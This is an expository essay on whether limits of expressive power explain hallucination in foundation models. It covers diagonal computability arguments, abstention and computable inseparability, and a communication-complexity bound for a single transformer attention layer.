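# Expressive power as an explanation of hallucination in foundation models

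## Hallucination, expressive power and the claim that links them

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a fluent output that a model presents as true but that is false or contradicts the prompt. The term is mostly applied to foundation models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced that name for models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. One of their examples was GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training, also called weights). They also warned that every adapted system inherits the defects of the underlying model, and hallucination is one such defect.

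Researchers disagree about why models hallucinate. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, sort the explanations into three: training and scoring reward guessing, no computable model can be right about everything, and human raters prefer answers that agree with them. An explanation related to the second concerns the model's architecture. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017, and theorists have proved that a transformer of a given size cannot compute certain functions. If correct answers sometimes need those functions, better training will not fix the resulting errors. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models*, trace hallucination to limits of this kind.

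### What counts as a hallucination

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available language model, for the birthday of first author Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three answers are factually wrong, since his birthday is in autumn, but detecting the errors requires information from outside the conversation.

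A model can also contradict its own prompt. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model summarizing an article which reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. The model writes that the regulator rejected it, an error that anyone can catch by checking the article.

Researchers call hallucinations that contradict the prompt intrinsic and the other kind extrinsic. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) draws nearly the same distinction with the terms faithfulness and factuality. The meanings of these terms are not settled. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) objects that the second pair confuses the source of an error with how a judge tests for it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts a proposal to separate hallucination from factuality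 and ask only whether a response matches the evidence the model was supposed to use. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) counts even a true statement as a hallucination if no training text supports it. Müller and colleagues cite a survey across fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage.

For questions about expressive power, a hallucination should be defined as a false answer, because the theorems compare a model's answer with the correct one regardless of where it came from. A lucky correct guess is therefore not a hallucination, however little basis the model had for it.

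The difference between contradicting the prompt and contradicting the world also bears on the cause of the error. When a model contradicts its prompt, it apparently had all the information it needed, so the processing must have failed. When it contradicts the world, the fact may never have been stored in its weights. Kalai and colleagues also asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3. This looks like a pure processing failure, but the input is partly responsible, because the model receives tokens rather than individual letters.

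Hallucination is distinct from error, which is a wider category, and from abstention. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible outputs into valid ones and errors. Their errors include "Greatings. How kan eye help?", which is misspelled but asserts nothing false. Abstention means answering "I don't know", or declining to answer, instead of guessing. They count abstentions as valid and point out that a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. Such a model is useless, but that is a separate problem from error.

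### One forward pass

A language model turns a text into a list of probabilities for what comes next. One run of that process is a forward pass, and in a transformer it goes like this:

1. A program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DEEPSEEK, for instance, becomes D, EEP, SEE and K.
2. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers, typically thousands of them) for each token and works in information about the token's position.
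3. The first layer's attention step updates each token's vector with a weighted average over that token and the ones before it.
4. A small network then transforms each vector on its own, without looking at the others. Further layers repeat steps 3 and 4, each with its own weights.
5. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and rescales the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

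Attention is the part that most of the theory is about. From each token's vector, the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it multiplies the query of i with the key of each token j up to i, which gives one number per pair, and it rescales those numbers into positive weights a(i,j) that sum to 1. Then

new vector of i = old vector of i + Σ a(i,j) × value of j.

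Real models run many such averages in parallel in each layer and combine the results. Information still moves between tokens only through these averages during a pass.

The system writes a sentence by picking one token according to the probabilities, appending it to the text and running the pass again. It produces false sentences the same way as true ones. If the weights contain nothing about Kalai's birthday, step 5 still produces probabilities for digits, and the system still picks some. This is probably why three attempts gave three different dates.

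The number of layers is fixed when engineers design the model, so a pass on "2 + 2 =" goes through as many layers as a pass on the product of two 100-digit numbers. A model can get more computation only by running more passes. Chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model writes and then reads before it answers, is one way to do that. The tokens also explain the trouble with DEEPSEEK. The model receives a code for EEP that contains no letters, so the spelling must also come from the weights.

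### Expressive power

Each setting of a model's weights computes one function from prompts to outputs. The model's expressive power is the set of functions that all possible settings compute, including settings that no training run would reach. An expressive limit is a proof that a given function lies outside this set.

Fu and colleagues state the idea as a test of approximation. A class of networks has sufficient expressive power for a class of target functions if, for every target f and every tolerance ε > 0, it contains a network h such that

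|f(x) − h(x)| ≤ ε for every input x.

The words "every input" make this a worst-case standard. A network that matches f on all inputs but one fails it, even if nobody ever enters that input.

The universal approximation theorem is compatible with limits on what a fixed transformer can compute as its prompts get longer. The theorem holds that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as you like. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe it as the mathematical assurance behind neural networks. But the theorem lets the network grow as the allowed error shrinks, whereas a deployed model has a fixed size. The theorem also assumes inputs of a fixed dimension from a bounded region, and prompts vary in length.

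Fu and colleagues widen the notion of expressive power to allow for prompting methods such as chain of thought, which can also change what a model can express. This is sensible, but it means that "the model cannot compute this" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how many passes the model may run.

Expressive limits apply to functions, and so to families of questions, not to single questions. For example, some setting of a network's weights correctly outputs "1" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, since the network can be set to output "1" for every prompt. But there may be no setting that correctly counts an arbitrary letter in an arbitrary string. Attributing a wrong answer to limited expressive power therefore requires specifying which family the question belongs to, and that choice is not always obvious.

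### Three sources of error

Lack of expressive power is only one reason for a trained network to be wrong. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, give the standard split. Write L for a network's average loss (its penalty for wrong outputs) over all the cases it could meet, and L̂ for its average loss on the training sample. Then:

- Approximation error is the lowest L that any network in the class achieves, minus the lowest L that any predictor whatever could achieve. No choice of weights removes it.
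- Statistical error is the largest gap between L and L̂ across the class. It arises because the sample is finite, so that a network can look good on the data and be bad elsewhere.
- Optimization error is the trained network's L̂ minus the lowest L̂ in the class. It arises when training stops short of the best weights for the data.

The trained network's loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most the approximation error, plus twice the statistical error, plus the optimization error. The approximation error depends on the model's expressive power. The other two errors concern learnability, or whether training on finite data finds weights for a function the model could express.

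To see how the parts add up, suppose the truth is the curve y = x² for x between 0 and 1, with all values of x equally likely, and the model can only represent straight lines.

| Line | What went wrong | Mean squared error | Added at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = x − 1/6 | Nothing except that lines do not bend; this is the best line there is | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| y = x/2 | The data were two points, at x = 0 and x = 1/2, and this line fits both perfectly | 0.0333 | 0.0278 |
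| y = x/4 | Training stopped halfway to that line | 0.0958 | 0.0625 |

The expressive limit here is real and easy to prove, and no amount of data will push the error below 0.0056. That minimum is about 6 percent of the error that a user of the last line would see. The share would change with other numbers, but the proof that no line fits a parabola would stay the same, so the proof can't be used to determine the share.

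The best line crosses the curve at two points, near x = 0.21 and x = 0.79, and is exactly right at both. So a model that cannot express the true function can still answer some questions correctly.

A larger class of functions, such as parabolas, can reduce the approximation error. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) describes the usual trade-off, in which a larger class fits the truth better but can also overfit the sample, so the loss from finite data may rise. Foundation models fit this picture badly. According to *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), some architectures in practical use have so many parameters that the classical trade-off suggests learning should be impossible, though the textbook adds that this does not prove learning is impossible.

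Kalai and colleagues apply the same distinction to language models. A family of models may be unable to represent a concept, as when straight lines are used to separate the inside of a circle from the outside, or the family may be able to represent it but the particular model fits badly. They class the DEEPSEEK failure under such "poor models" because DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out a chain of thought, spells the word letter by letter and gets the count right. That comparison assumes the two models had similar training data. It also leaves open which fault V3 has, since both would produce the same wrong count. There may be no weights that would let it count letters in one pass, or such weights may exist and training didn't find them.

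### The claim

Fu and colleagues build their survey around a similar three-way division: generalisation (whether performance on the training data carries over to new data), expressive power, and what they call dynamic behavior (the path that training takes through the possible weights). A table early in the survey matches these three kinds of analysis to nine features of foundation models. Chain of thought has ticks for generalisation and expressive power, while hallucination has one only for expressive power.

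Fu and colleagues make the causal claim explicitly in the text, although the table can be read as only recording which tools the survey applies where. They acknowledge that foundation models do well on many tasks, but argue that nobody can guarantee performance in the worst cases, "where their expressive abilities are most challenged". They say that when a model hallucinates, it is often because it has met a situation near that worst case. They expect this insight to lead to algorithms that mitigate or detect hallucination more effectively.

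That claim depends heavily on the word "often", but Fu and colleagues offer no frequency count to support it. They also don't explain how to tell whether a question is near the worst case. Their main theorem is a diagonal argument that takes any given list of models and constructs a truth that every model on the list gets wrong, and it contains no measure of nearness.

The example Fu and colleagues give doesn't support their claim either. ChatGPT, asked to name politicians born in New York, listed Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg, who were born in Chicago and Boston. Fu and colleagues believe that limited expressive power explains this type of mistake, but it is unclear which computation would be impossible here. The task is to recall the birthplaces of a few very famous people, which models do routinely. Perhaps producing the whole list at once is too much for the network, but they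 don't make that argument. In their closing remarks, they attribute only "some" hallucination to limited expressive power. They also mention training data that stop at a cutoff date, which is a different cause.

None of this refutes the claim. It does suggest treating it as several claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

1. Some questions need a function that the model cannot compute.
2. On these questions the model must err or abstain.
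3. It errs.
4. The hallucinations that people meet in use are largely of this kind.

An expressive limit proves premise 1, where "questions" means a family of questions. Premise 2 then follows by logic if we read it with the parabola in mind. The model may answer some questions in the family correctly, but it can't do so for all of them, and where it fails, it gives either a false answer or none.

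The proof shows no more than that, because a network can always ignore the prompt and output a constant "I don't know". No theorem about hard functions rules this out. Kalai and colleagues describe a slightly more useful system, which has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. There are infinitely many functions that this system cannot compute, yet it never hallucinates.

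One of their own results depends on leaving out abstention. A trigram model, an old kind of language model, predicts each word from the previous two. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model must respond identically to both. If the only permitted endings are "her mind" and "his mind", and the prompts are equally common, its error rate is at least 1/2. Here an expressive limit leads directly to false output, but only because the set-up doesn't allow "I don't know". If that response is allowed, the trigram model can give it to both prompts, with an error rate of zero.

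A decent reply is that a useful model can't abstain on everything. It has to answer where it can and abstain where it can't, and telling these cases apart is itself a function that might also lie outside the model's expressive power. That would make it hard to abstain only where necessary, but it wouldn't make error unavoidable, since the model could still decline the entire family of questions, including those it would have got right. Models don't do this because of what their training data and scoring reward, so support for premise 3 has to come from there. Premise 4 is a claim about the hallucinations models actually produce, so testing it requires examining them.

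Even premise 1 is really several premises, since theorists have proved limits in at least four senses:

- Computability: there are functions that no algorithm computes, and so no model of any size computes them either.
- Information passed: an attention layer of a given size can carry only so many bits between tokens, and some questions require it to bring together more than that.
- Depth: a fixed number of layers allows a fixed number of consecutive steps, so under standard assumptions in complexity theory some problems outgrow a single forward pass as they get longer.
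- Storage: finitely many weights of finite precision hold finitely many bits, which puts a ceiling on the number of unrelated facts a model can contain.

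## The argument from computability

A function is computable if some program finishes on every input and outputs the function's value. A language model is a program, so whatever it does is computable, no matter how large it is or how many passes it runs. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, used this fact to argue that no language model can be free of hallucination. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, think this conclusion can't explain practical problems, but they point out that Wikipedia and a journalist's article present it as a fundamental limitation.

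Xu and colleagues work in a simplified "formal world". A ground truth function f assigns each prompt s exactly one correct answer f(s), and they assume that some program computes f. A model is a function h that returns an answer to every prompt in finite time. Developers can train it on as many correct pairs (s, f(s)) as they like, provided that training eventually stops. The model hallucinates with respect to f if

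h(s) ≠ f(s) for at least one prompt s.

This definition of hallucination is much stricter than ordinary usage. One wrong answer among infinitely many prompts is enough for a model to count as hallucinating, and "I don't know" counts as wrong unless f(s) is those words.

### The diagonal construction

Every prompt is a finite string, so we can list all possible prompts as s0, s1, s2, .... Suppose we can also list the models as h0, h1, h2, .... Xu and colleagues list each stage of training separately, so a model before training and the same model after one example count as two entries. The table shows part of the grid of each model's answer to each prompt, with made-up numbers as answers.

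| | s0 | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h0 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| h1 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| h2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Truth by the diagonal rule | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Truth by the cumulative rule | 5 | 4 | 7 |

The diagonal rule defines the true answers by adding 1 to each answer on the diagonal (4, 2 and 5). Every model in the table is then right twice and wrong once. Even if the table goes on forever, model h_k is wrong on prompt s_k, so no model on the list is right on every prompt.

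The cumulative rule makes the models fail on more prompts. For prompt s_i, it sets the correct answer to 1 more than the largest answer given by any model from h0 to h_i. This makes h0 wrong on every prompt, h1 wrong from s1 onwards, h2 wrong from s2 onwards, and so on, so every model fails on infinitely many prompts. (In the table, h2 is also wrong on s1, but that is a coincidence.)

If a program can list the models, both truths are computable, because a program can run the relevant models and add 1.

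### One truth for all models, or one for each

However, no program can list exactly the functions that finish on every input. If one could, and h_i were the i-th function on its list, the function that takes i to h_i(i) + 1 would also finish on every input, but it would differ from every function on the list.

Xu and colleagues therefore prove that, for any set of models that a program can list, there is a single computable truth on which every model in the set fails infinitely often. One such set contains all the models that a given checking program can prove will always finish, and they argue that real models belong to it by design. For computable models in general, they prove only that each model fails infinitely often on some truth, which, as they acknowledge in a footnote, can differ between models.

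The weaker result is almost trivial for a single finished model, because we can define the truth as the model's answer plus 1. Suzuki and colleagues strengthen it to a single truth on which every computable model errs. A list of all computable models exists mathematically, even though no program can print it. The truth is no longer computable, because a program that computed it would be a model that never errs.

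| Result | Models it covers | Same truth for all? | Computable truth? | Failures per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, provable models | Those a given checker can prove always finish | Yes | Yes | At least one |
| Xu and colleagues, listable models | Any set that a program can list | Yes | Yes | Infinitely many |
| Xu and colleagues, all models | Every computable model | No | Yes | Infinitely many |
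| Suzuki and colleagues | Every computable model | Yes | No | Infinitely many |

In an appendix, Xu and colleagues also prove a result that counts against their conclusion. For any listable set of computable ground truth functions, some model can learn each function from finitely many examples and then make no errors. A set with one member is listable, so for every computable ground truth function there is a model that makes no errors. Their "fundamental question" is whether, for any ground truth function, developers can train a model that matches it. They answer no, but that is correct only if one model must be able to learn every possible ground truth function, and the world has only one.

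*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) interprets the same construction as proof that a model, however well trained, will always hallucinate on specific queries. This overstates the result, because the proof chooses which answers count as correct, and no query in the list is difficult in itself. For example, h0 fails on prompt s1 in the table under the cumulative rule only because we set the correct answer to 4.

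### Models that must finish in polynomial time

Xu and colleagues do name some ordinary problems. Current models run in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps is at most a fixed polynomial in the length m of the prompt. Such a model can't compute a function that needs more steps than that. Their examples are:

- writing out every string of length m over two letters, of which there are 2^m
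- deciding whether a statement is provable in Presburger arithmetic, a theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication, where the time needed is doubly exponential
- subset sum, or whether some of m given integers add up to a target
- satisfiability, or whether some choice of true and false for m variables makes a formula true.

For subset sum and satisfiability, the claim rests on the widely held conjecture that P ≠ NP. These examples support premise 1 (that some questions need a function the model cannot compute) better than the diagonal theorems do, because their correct answers are defined without reference to any model. However, the listing problem is hard for a fairly trivial reason, since writing 2^m strings takes at least 2^m steps by any method.

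It is also the problem they tested, between December 2023 and May 2024. They asked five models to list all strings of length m, ran each model three times per task, and counted a success if any run was complete and correct, even if it repeated strings.

| Model | Longest strings solved, two letters (tested up to 7) | Longest strings solved, three letters (tested up to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 2 | 1 |
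| Llama 3 (70B, compressed) | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 | 5 |

These results are consistent with the theory, as Xu and colleagues say, but the theory doesn't explain them. A limit on running time describes what happens as m grows, not the value of m at which a model should fail. At m = 7 the full answer has 128 strings and 896 characters, and Xu and colleagues note with some surprise that this is far below the text length limit of every model they tested. The prompt also forbade answering with a script, though a script of a few lines would have solved the task for any m.

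The clearest evidence against the running-time explanation comes from GPT-4 Turbo, which listed all strings of length 5 over a, b and c but failed when the letters were x, y and z. The two tasks need the same number of steps, so the time limit can't explain why the model failed only one of them.

Two further experiments in the same paper have the same problem. In one, the models saw examples of an order relation on strings of a and b, then judged new statements about it. The relation was the usual order of binary numbers, with a and b as the digits. All five models failed in every condition, although "unknown" was a permitted answer. In the other, the models had to return the nth character of a string. None could give the fifth character of a string of 256 characters or more. Both functions are very easy to compute. Xu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few examples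 of counting and indexing, or that the models fall short of their theoretical limits. Both suggestions concern learnability, so the failures in the experiments meant to illustrate an expressive limit were mostly of another kind.

### From the formal world to real questions

An obvious objection to the diagonal theorems is that real facts don't depend on the model's answers. Kalai's birthday, for example, was fixed long before anyone built DeepSeek-V3. Another theorem by Xu and colleagues, about orderings of strings, makes the truth depend on the model especially clearly. They construct an ordering in stages, at each stage asking the partly trained model which of two new strings comes first and then defining the order the other way round, so the model is always wrong.

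They reply that the formal world is part of the real one, so anything inevitable in the formal world is inevitable in the real one too. This argument needs at least one real family of questions that no model can always answer correctly. The standard candidate is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in all cases. If one could, you could write a second program that uses it to predict the second program's own behavior and then does the opposite. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) takes halting as the ground truth and concludes that any model must give false answers on infinitely many programs. The number has to be infinite because a developer could correct finitely many mistakes with a lookup table.

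This answers the objection, because people do ask chatbots whether their code will terminate, and the correct answer doesn't depend on the chatbot. But the argument only works for families of questions rich enough to encode arbitrary programs, and some authors apply it much more widely. *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) argues from the halting problem and its relatives that every stage of a language model's work, from collecting training data to generating text, has a non-zero probability of producing hallucinations. It calls these "structural hallucinations" and holds that no architecture, dataset or fact-checking can remove them. Yet its examples include a blood sugar reading given as 150 instead of 120 and Neil Armstrong walking on the moon in 1959, both of which a lookup table with two entries would get right. Undecidability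 shows that every program fails on some input, but how probable that input is depends entirely on what people ask.

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one step of this kind of argument as a reduction of self-detection to the halting problem. That would concern a model's ability to recognise its own errors, which is different from making them. (The possibility of automated detection is a topic of its own, which *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* ties to the classical problem of identifying a language from examples.)

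*Loki's Dance of Illusions* also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some propositions can be neither proved nor disproved, and that models must therefore hallucinate about them. Suzuki and colleagues answer this well with the example of the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms of set theory. A model can give that fact as a correct answer when asked about the hypothesis.

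Another objection is that most questions have several right answers, while f allows only one. The definition counts "Paris." as a hallucination if f returns "Paris". Suzuki and colleagues fix this by replacing the single answer with a set of acceptable answers and counting a hallucination only when the model's output falls outside the set. The diagonal argument still works. For s2 in the table, the set could contain every string except 5 and 6, and all three models would still be wrong.

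### Infinitely many failures with almost no probability

Suppose people enter prompt s0 half of the time, s1 a quarter, s2 an eighth, and so on. Then the prompts from s_k onwards have a combined probability of (1/2)^k. Under the cumulative rule, the proof guarantees infinitely many failures for model h20, starting at s20, but together they come up less than once in a million prompts.

Suzuki and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. It states that there is a training algorithm such that, for every truth (computable or not), every probability distribution over prompts and every target rate above zero, enough training data will almost certainly bring the rate of hallucination below the target. In lecture slides of the same title, Suzuki explains that the inevitability result holds for the worst truth and for any data and algorithm, so a rebuttal must also hold for the worst truth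 but can choose the data and algorithm.

The algorithm in the proof is a "rote memorizer". It stores every training pair, repeats the stored answer if it has seen the prompt before, and otherwise returns an empty string. With enough data it will have seen nearly all short prompts, and very long prompts are rare. It works only if all the training answers are acceptable and the training prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. It also needs an impractical amount of data, since 26 letters and a space form about 4 × 10^28 different strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues don't recommend the algorithm, and they show that no other algorithm can succeed with much less data without further assumptions about language.

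They conclude that where hallucination is a practical problem, the data or the algorithm is to blame, and that the problem is not innately inevitable. This seems right as far as the diagonal argument goes, because that argument doesn't set a minimum rate of hallucination. But "the algorithm" is a broad category that explicitly includes computational complexity. The memorizer also grows with its training data, whereas a deployed transformer has a fixed size, so their theorem doesn't settle whether limits on a transformer's size and depth keep its error rate above some minimum.

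Defenders of inevitability have two replies. Xu and colleagues fairly point out that they asked whether hallucination can be eliminated, which a theorem about small error rates does not answer. They are optimistic that its severity can be reduced, and they list measuring the risk on real problems as an open question. Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, questions whether models are used on the same distribution they were trained on. He allows that hallucinations may be mitigated if they are, but thinks they become inevitable in an unbounded environment. This worry is more serious in practice, since people keep asking about new things. But it concerns generalization from data, like the statistical lower bounds on hallucination, and would arise even if every truth were trivial to compute.

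A real model also has a maximum prompt length, whereas the theorems let h accept any finite string. With a maximum length there are finitely many possible prompts, and a finite table of answers is always computable. Every failure the theorems guarantee could therefore be on a prompt longer than the maximum. A defender can correctly reply that the table would be too large to build, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 prompts of just ten tokens, but that reply relies on the limited size of the model rather than on computability.

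### How much a system can answer without hallucinating

In the results so far, the system has had to answer every prompt. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, considers systems that respond to yes-or-no questions with Yes, No or Abstain, and counts only a wrong Yes or No as a hallucination. He calls a system sound if it never hallucinates on a family of questions, and says it covers a set of questions if it answers Yes or No to all of them. A system that always abstains is sound but covers nothing, so the question is how much a sound system can cover.

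A textbook example shows where the difficulty lies. Consider questions of the form "Does program p print 1 when its input is its own text?" Let A be the programs that print 1, and B the programs that print 0. All other programs print something else or run forever, and on those the system is free to abstain. We want a system F that always responds, with Yes for everything in A and No for everything in B. Given such an F, write a program q that works as follows:

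1. Read the text of a program p.
2. Ask F whether p prints 1 when its input is its own text.
3. If F responds Yes, print 0. If F responds No or Abstain, print 1.

Now suppose q receives its own text as input. If F responds Yes, q prints 0, so F is wrong. If F responds No, q prints 1, so F is wrong again. If F abstains, q also prints 1, so F has made no false statement but has missed a question in A. A sound system therefore has to abstain here, even though anyone can run q and see it print 1.

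Imamura describes this kind of failure as a separation problem. The questions to which F responds Yes would form a set that contains all of A and none of B, and a program could decide membership in this set by running F. For some pairs A and B, called computably inseparable, no such set exists. So no program that always responds can be sound and also cover both sets in such a pair. Imamura claims to state more clearly what abstention can and can't do, but not to add new mathematics.

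His own example uses a formal theory that includes ordinary arithmetic. The sentences that the theory proves and the sentences that it refutes are computably inseparable. Suppose that users ask whether a given sentence is provable, and compare four systems:

| System | Does it hallucinate? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Always abstains | No | Nothing |
| Searches for a proof or refutation for n steps, then abstains | No | Sentences settled within n steps |
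| Searches with no time limit | No | All settled sentences, but it never responds to the others |
| Always answers Yes or No | Yes, on some sentences | Everything |

Whatever limit n the designer picks, some theorem has a longer proof. Removing the limit lets the system answer every settled sentence, but it then runs forever on the unsettled ones, with no way to detect that it should stop.

Raising n always helps, so there is no best sound system. There is also no settled sentence that every sound system must decline to answer, because a designer can always add the answer by hand. The theorem therefore can't be used to determine which questions a model should abstain from.

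The obstruction also does not apply in simpler domains. Presburger arithmetic, one of the hard problems for polynomial-time models, is decidable, so a program with enough time could answer every question about it correctly. Imamura adds that decidability does not establish whether a deployed language model will do so. Birthdays and birthplaces are simpler still, since there are only finitely many people to ask about.

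This makes premise 2 precise. In rich enough domains, a model that always responds must sometimes err or abstain on questions that have a definite answer. Premise 3, that the model errs, is still unsupported, because the system that searches for n steps never outputs a false statement.

### What this shows about transformers

These proofs don't depend on the transformer architecture. Xu and colleagues stress that their result holds for any architecture, training procedure or prompting method, and that chain of thought can't eliminate hallucination. Imamura's result covers neural, symbolic, statistical and rule-based systems. The theorems apply equally to a search engine, a chess program or a hypothetical spreadsheet with unlimited memory.

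A limit that all programs share can't explain why one model hallucinates more than another, or why DeepSeek-R1 counts the Ds in DEEPSEEK correctly when DeepSeek-V3 does not. It also gives no reason to expect fewer hallucinations from a different architecture. Fu and colleagues use a diagonal argument that applies to all programs, so their theorem doesn't identify a weakness specific to foundation models. A single forward pass can do far less than an arbitrary program because it has to finish after a fixed number of layers, but the diagonal argument doesn't use this limit.

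## How much information one attention layer can pass on

The computability theorems apply to a transformer as they would to any other program. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) examine its attention layers to ask whether hallucination has root causes in the architecture. They prove that one attention layer can move only a limited number of bits between tokens, and that answering some simple questions requires moving more.

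Their opening example is a question about the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father. In an earlier paper by other researchers, a model answered it wrong even though the prompt stated that Frédéric's father was Nicolas Chopin and that Nicolas was born on 15 April 1771. The question requires function composition, applying one function (birthday-of) to the result of another (father-of).

### The composition task

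The formal version of the task is a prompt in three parts:

1. n sentences that describe a function g, such as "the mother of John is Helen"
2. n sentences that describe a function f, such as "Helen is a doctor"
3. a query about some x, such as "what is the profession of John's mother?"

The correct answer is f(g(x)), and the layer must produce it at the position of the token "John". Each function has n possible inputs and n possible outputs.

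Suppose the layer runs H averages in parallel (called heads), each head's value vectors contain d numbers, and the layer computes every number to p bits. Theorem 1 states that the layer can't answer all such prompts correctly if

H(d + 1)p < n log n,

where the logarithm is to base 2. If R is the difference between the two sides, the layer answers a random query about random functions wrongly with a probability of at least R / (3n log n). An abstention counts as a wrong answer here, so the theorem supports premise 1 (that some questions need a function the model cannot compute) but not premise 3 (that the model then hallucinates).

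### Faye, Grace and Xavier

The proof comes from communication complexity, which studies how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each of them holds a different part of it. Each person has unlimited computing power, so only the number of bits exchanged matters.

Peng and colleagues imagine three agents. Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and all three know x. Faye and Grace can each send a message to Xavier, but not to each other, and Xavier must then output f(g(x)). The argument runs as follows:

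1. Let Grace send as much as she likes. All Xavier needs from her is g(x), which is Helen.
2. Xavier now needs Helen's profession. Faye knows it, but she doesn't know that Helen is the person who matters, so her message has to cover everybody.
3. There are n^n possible functions f, because each of the n inputs has n possible outputs. With B bits, Faye can send 2^B different messages.
4. If B is less than n log n, there are fewer messages than functions. By the pigeonhole principle, at least two functions lead Faye to send the same message.
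5. Those two functions disagree about somebody. If that person is John's mother, Xavier receives the same information in both cases and must be wrong in one of them.

For example, suppose Helen and Eve are each either a doctor or a teacher. That gives four possible functions, and Faye can indicate which one is correct with two bits. If she can send only one bit, at least two functions must share a message. The trigram model had the same problem because it could not distinguish "She lost it" from "He lost it".

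### What crosses in an attention layer

It remains to show that an attention layer is like Faye with a short message. In each head, the new information for John's token is a weighted average over the prompt. If we group the tokens by who supplied them and leave the rescaling of the weights to the end, this average is

(F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′).

F is the sum of the value vectors of Faye's tokens, each multiplied by its unscaled weight, and F′ is the sum of those weights. G and G′ are the same quantities for Grace's tokens, and X and X′ for the query.

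If some layer could solve the task, the agents could solve it by carrying out that layer's computation. Faye can calculate F and F′ because they depend only on her own tokens and on John's, which she knows. She sends them to Xavier, Grace sends him G and G′, and Xavier adds, divides, and finishes the computation. F consists of d numbers and F′ is one number, so Faye sends (d + 1)p bits per head, or H(d + 1)p bits in total. By the pigeonhole argument, this total must be at least n log n for the agents to succeed.

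If a layer has 96 heads with 128 numbers per head, as GPT-3's layers do, and each number takes 16 bits, then 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits cross, however many sentences Faye has.

| n | Bits needed (n log n) | Bits that cross | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 132,877 | 198,144 | None |
| 14,350 | 198,156 | 198,144 | Almost 0% |
| 20,000 | 285,754 | 198,144 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1,660,964 | 198,144 | 29% |

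The guaranteed rate never goes above one third, because R can't exceed n log n. The formula is somewhat loose because it simplifies an earlier step in the proof, Fano's inequality, which gives about 25% for n = 20,000. Peng and colleagues also describe a simple strategy in which Faye sends as many values of f as will fit. At n = 20,000 she would have to leave out about 31% of them, so Xavier would be wrong at most 31% of the time.

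The bound takes effect only for very long prompts. The Chopin question needs two facts, while the prompt at n = 14,350 contains 28,700 facts, or roughly 200,000 tokens if each fact takes seven.

### What is actually impossible

Grace plays a very small part in the proof, since she can send g(x) without it counting toward the communication limit. Peng and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that their impossibility result is arguably about evaluating f alone. The same reasoning applies to a prompt that lists the birthplaces of many famous people and ends "where was Einstein born?", if the answer must appear at the last token.

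Language models answer such questions all the time, but a single layer has difficulty because the last token is the question mark, not "Einstein". The question mark's query vector depends only on the question mark and its position, so it can't direct attention to Einstein's birthplace specifically. The layer can only collect a summary of everyone's birthplace, and with enough people the summary doesn't fit in its output. Composition has the same problem one step later. Attention from John's token can retrieve Helen's name, but the layer is then finished and can't use the name for a second lookup.

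A second layer removes the obstacle. Suppose for simplicity that each fact occupies one token:

1. In the first layer, John's query matches the fact about his mother, and the average brings Helen's name into John's vector.
2. In the second layer, the query is computed from the updated vector, so it can match the fact about Helen and retrieve "doctor".

Each step has to move only one name, which takes about 14 bits when n is 20,000. Faye needed n log n bits because she had to describe all of f before anyone knew which value was needed.

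So the most serious objection to Theorem 1 as an explanation of hallucination is that nobody uses a language model with one layer. Peng and colleagues say openly that the result breaks down for multiple layers, though they suspect that deeper models have a similar weakness. (They also prove a separate result for deeper models, which depends on unproven conjectures about memory.)

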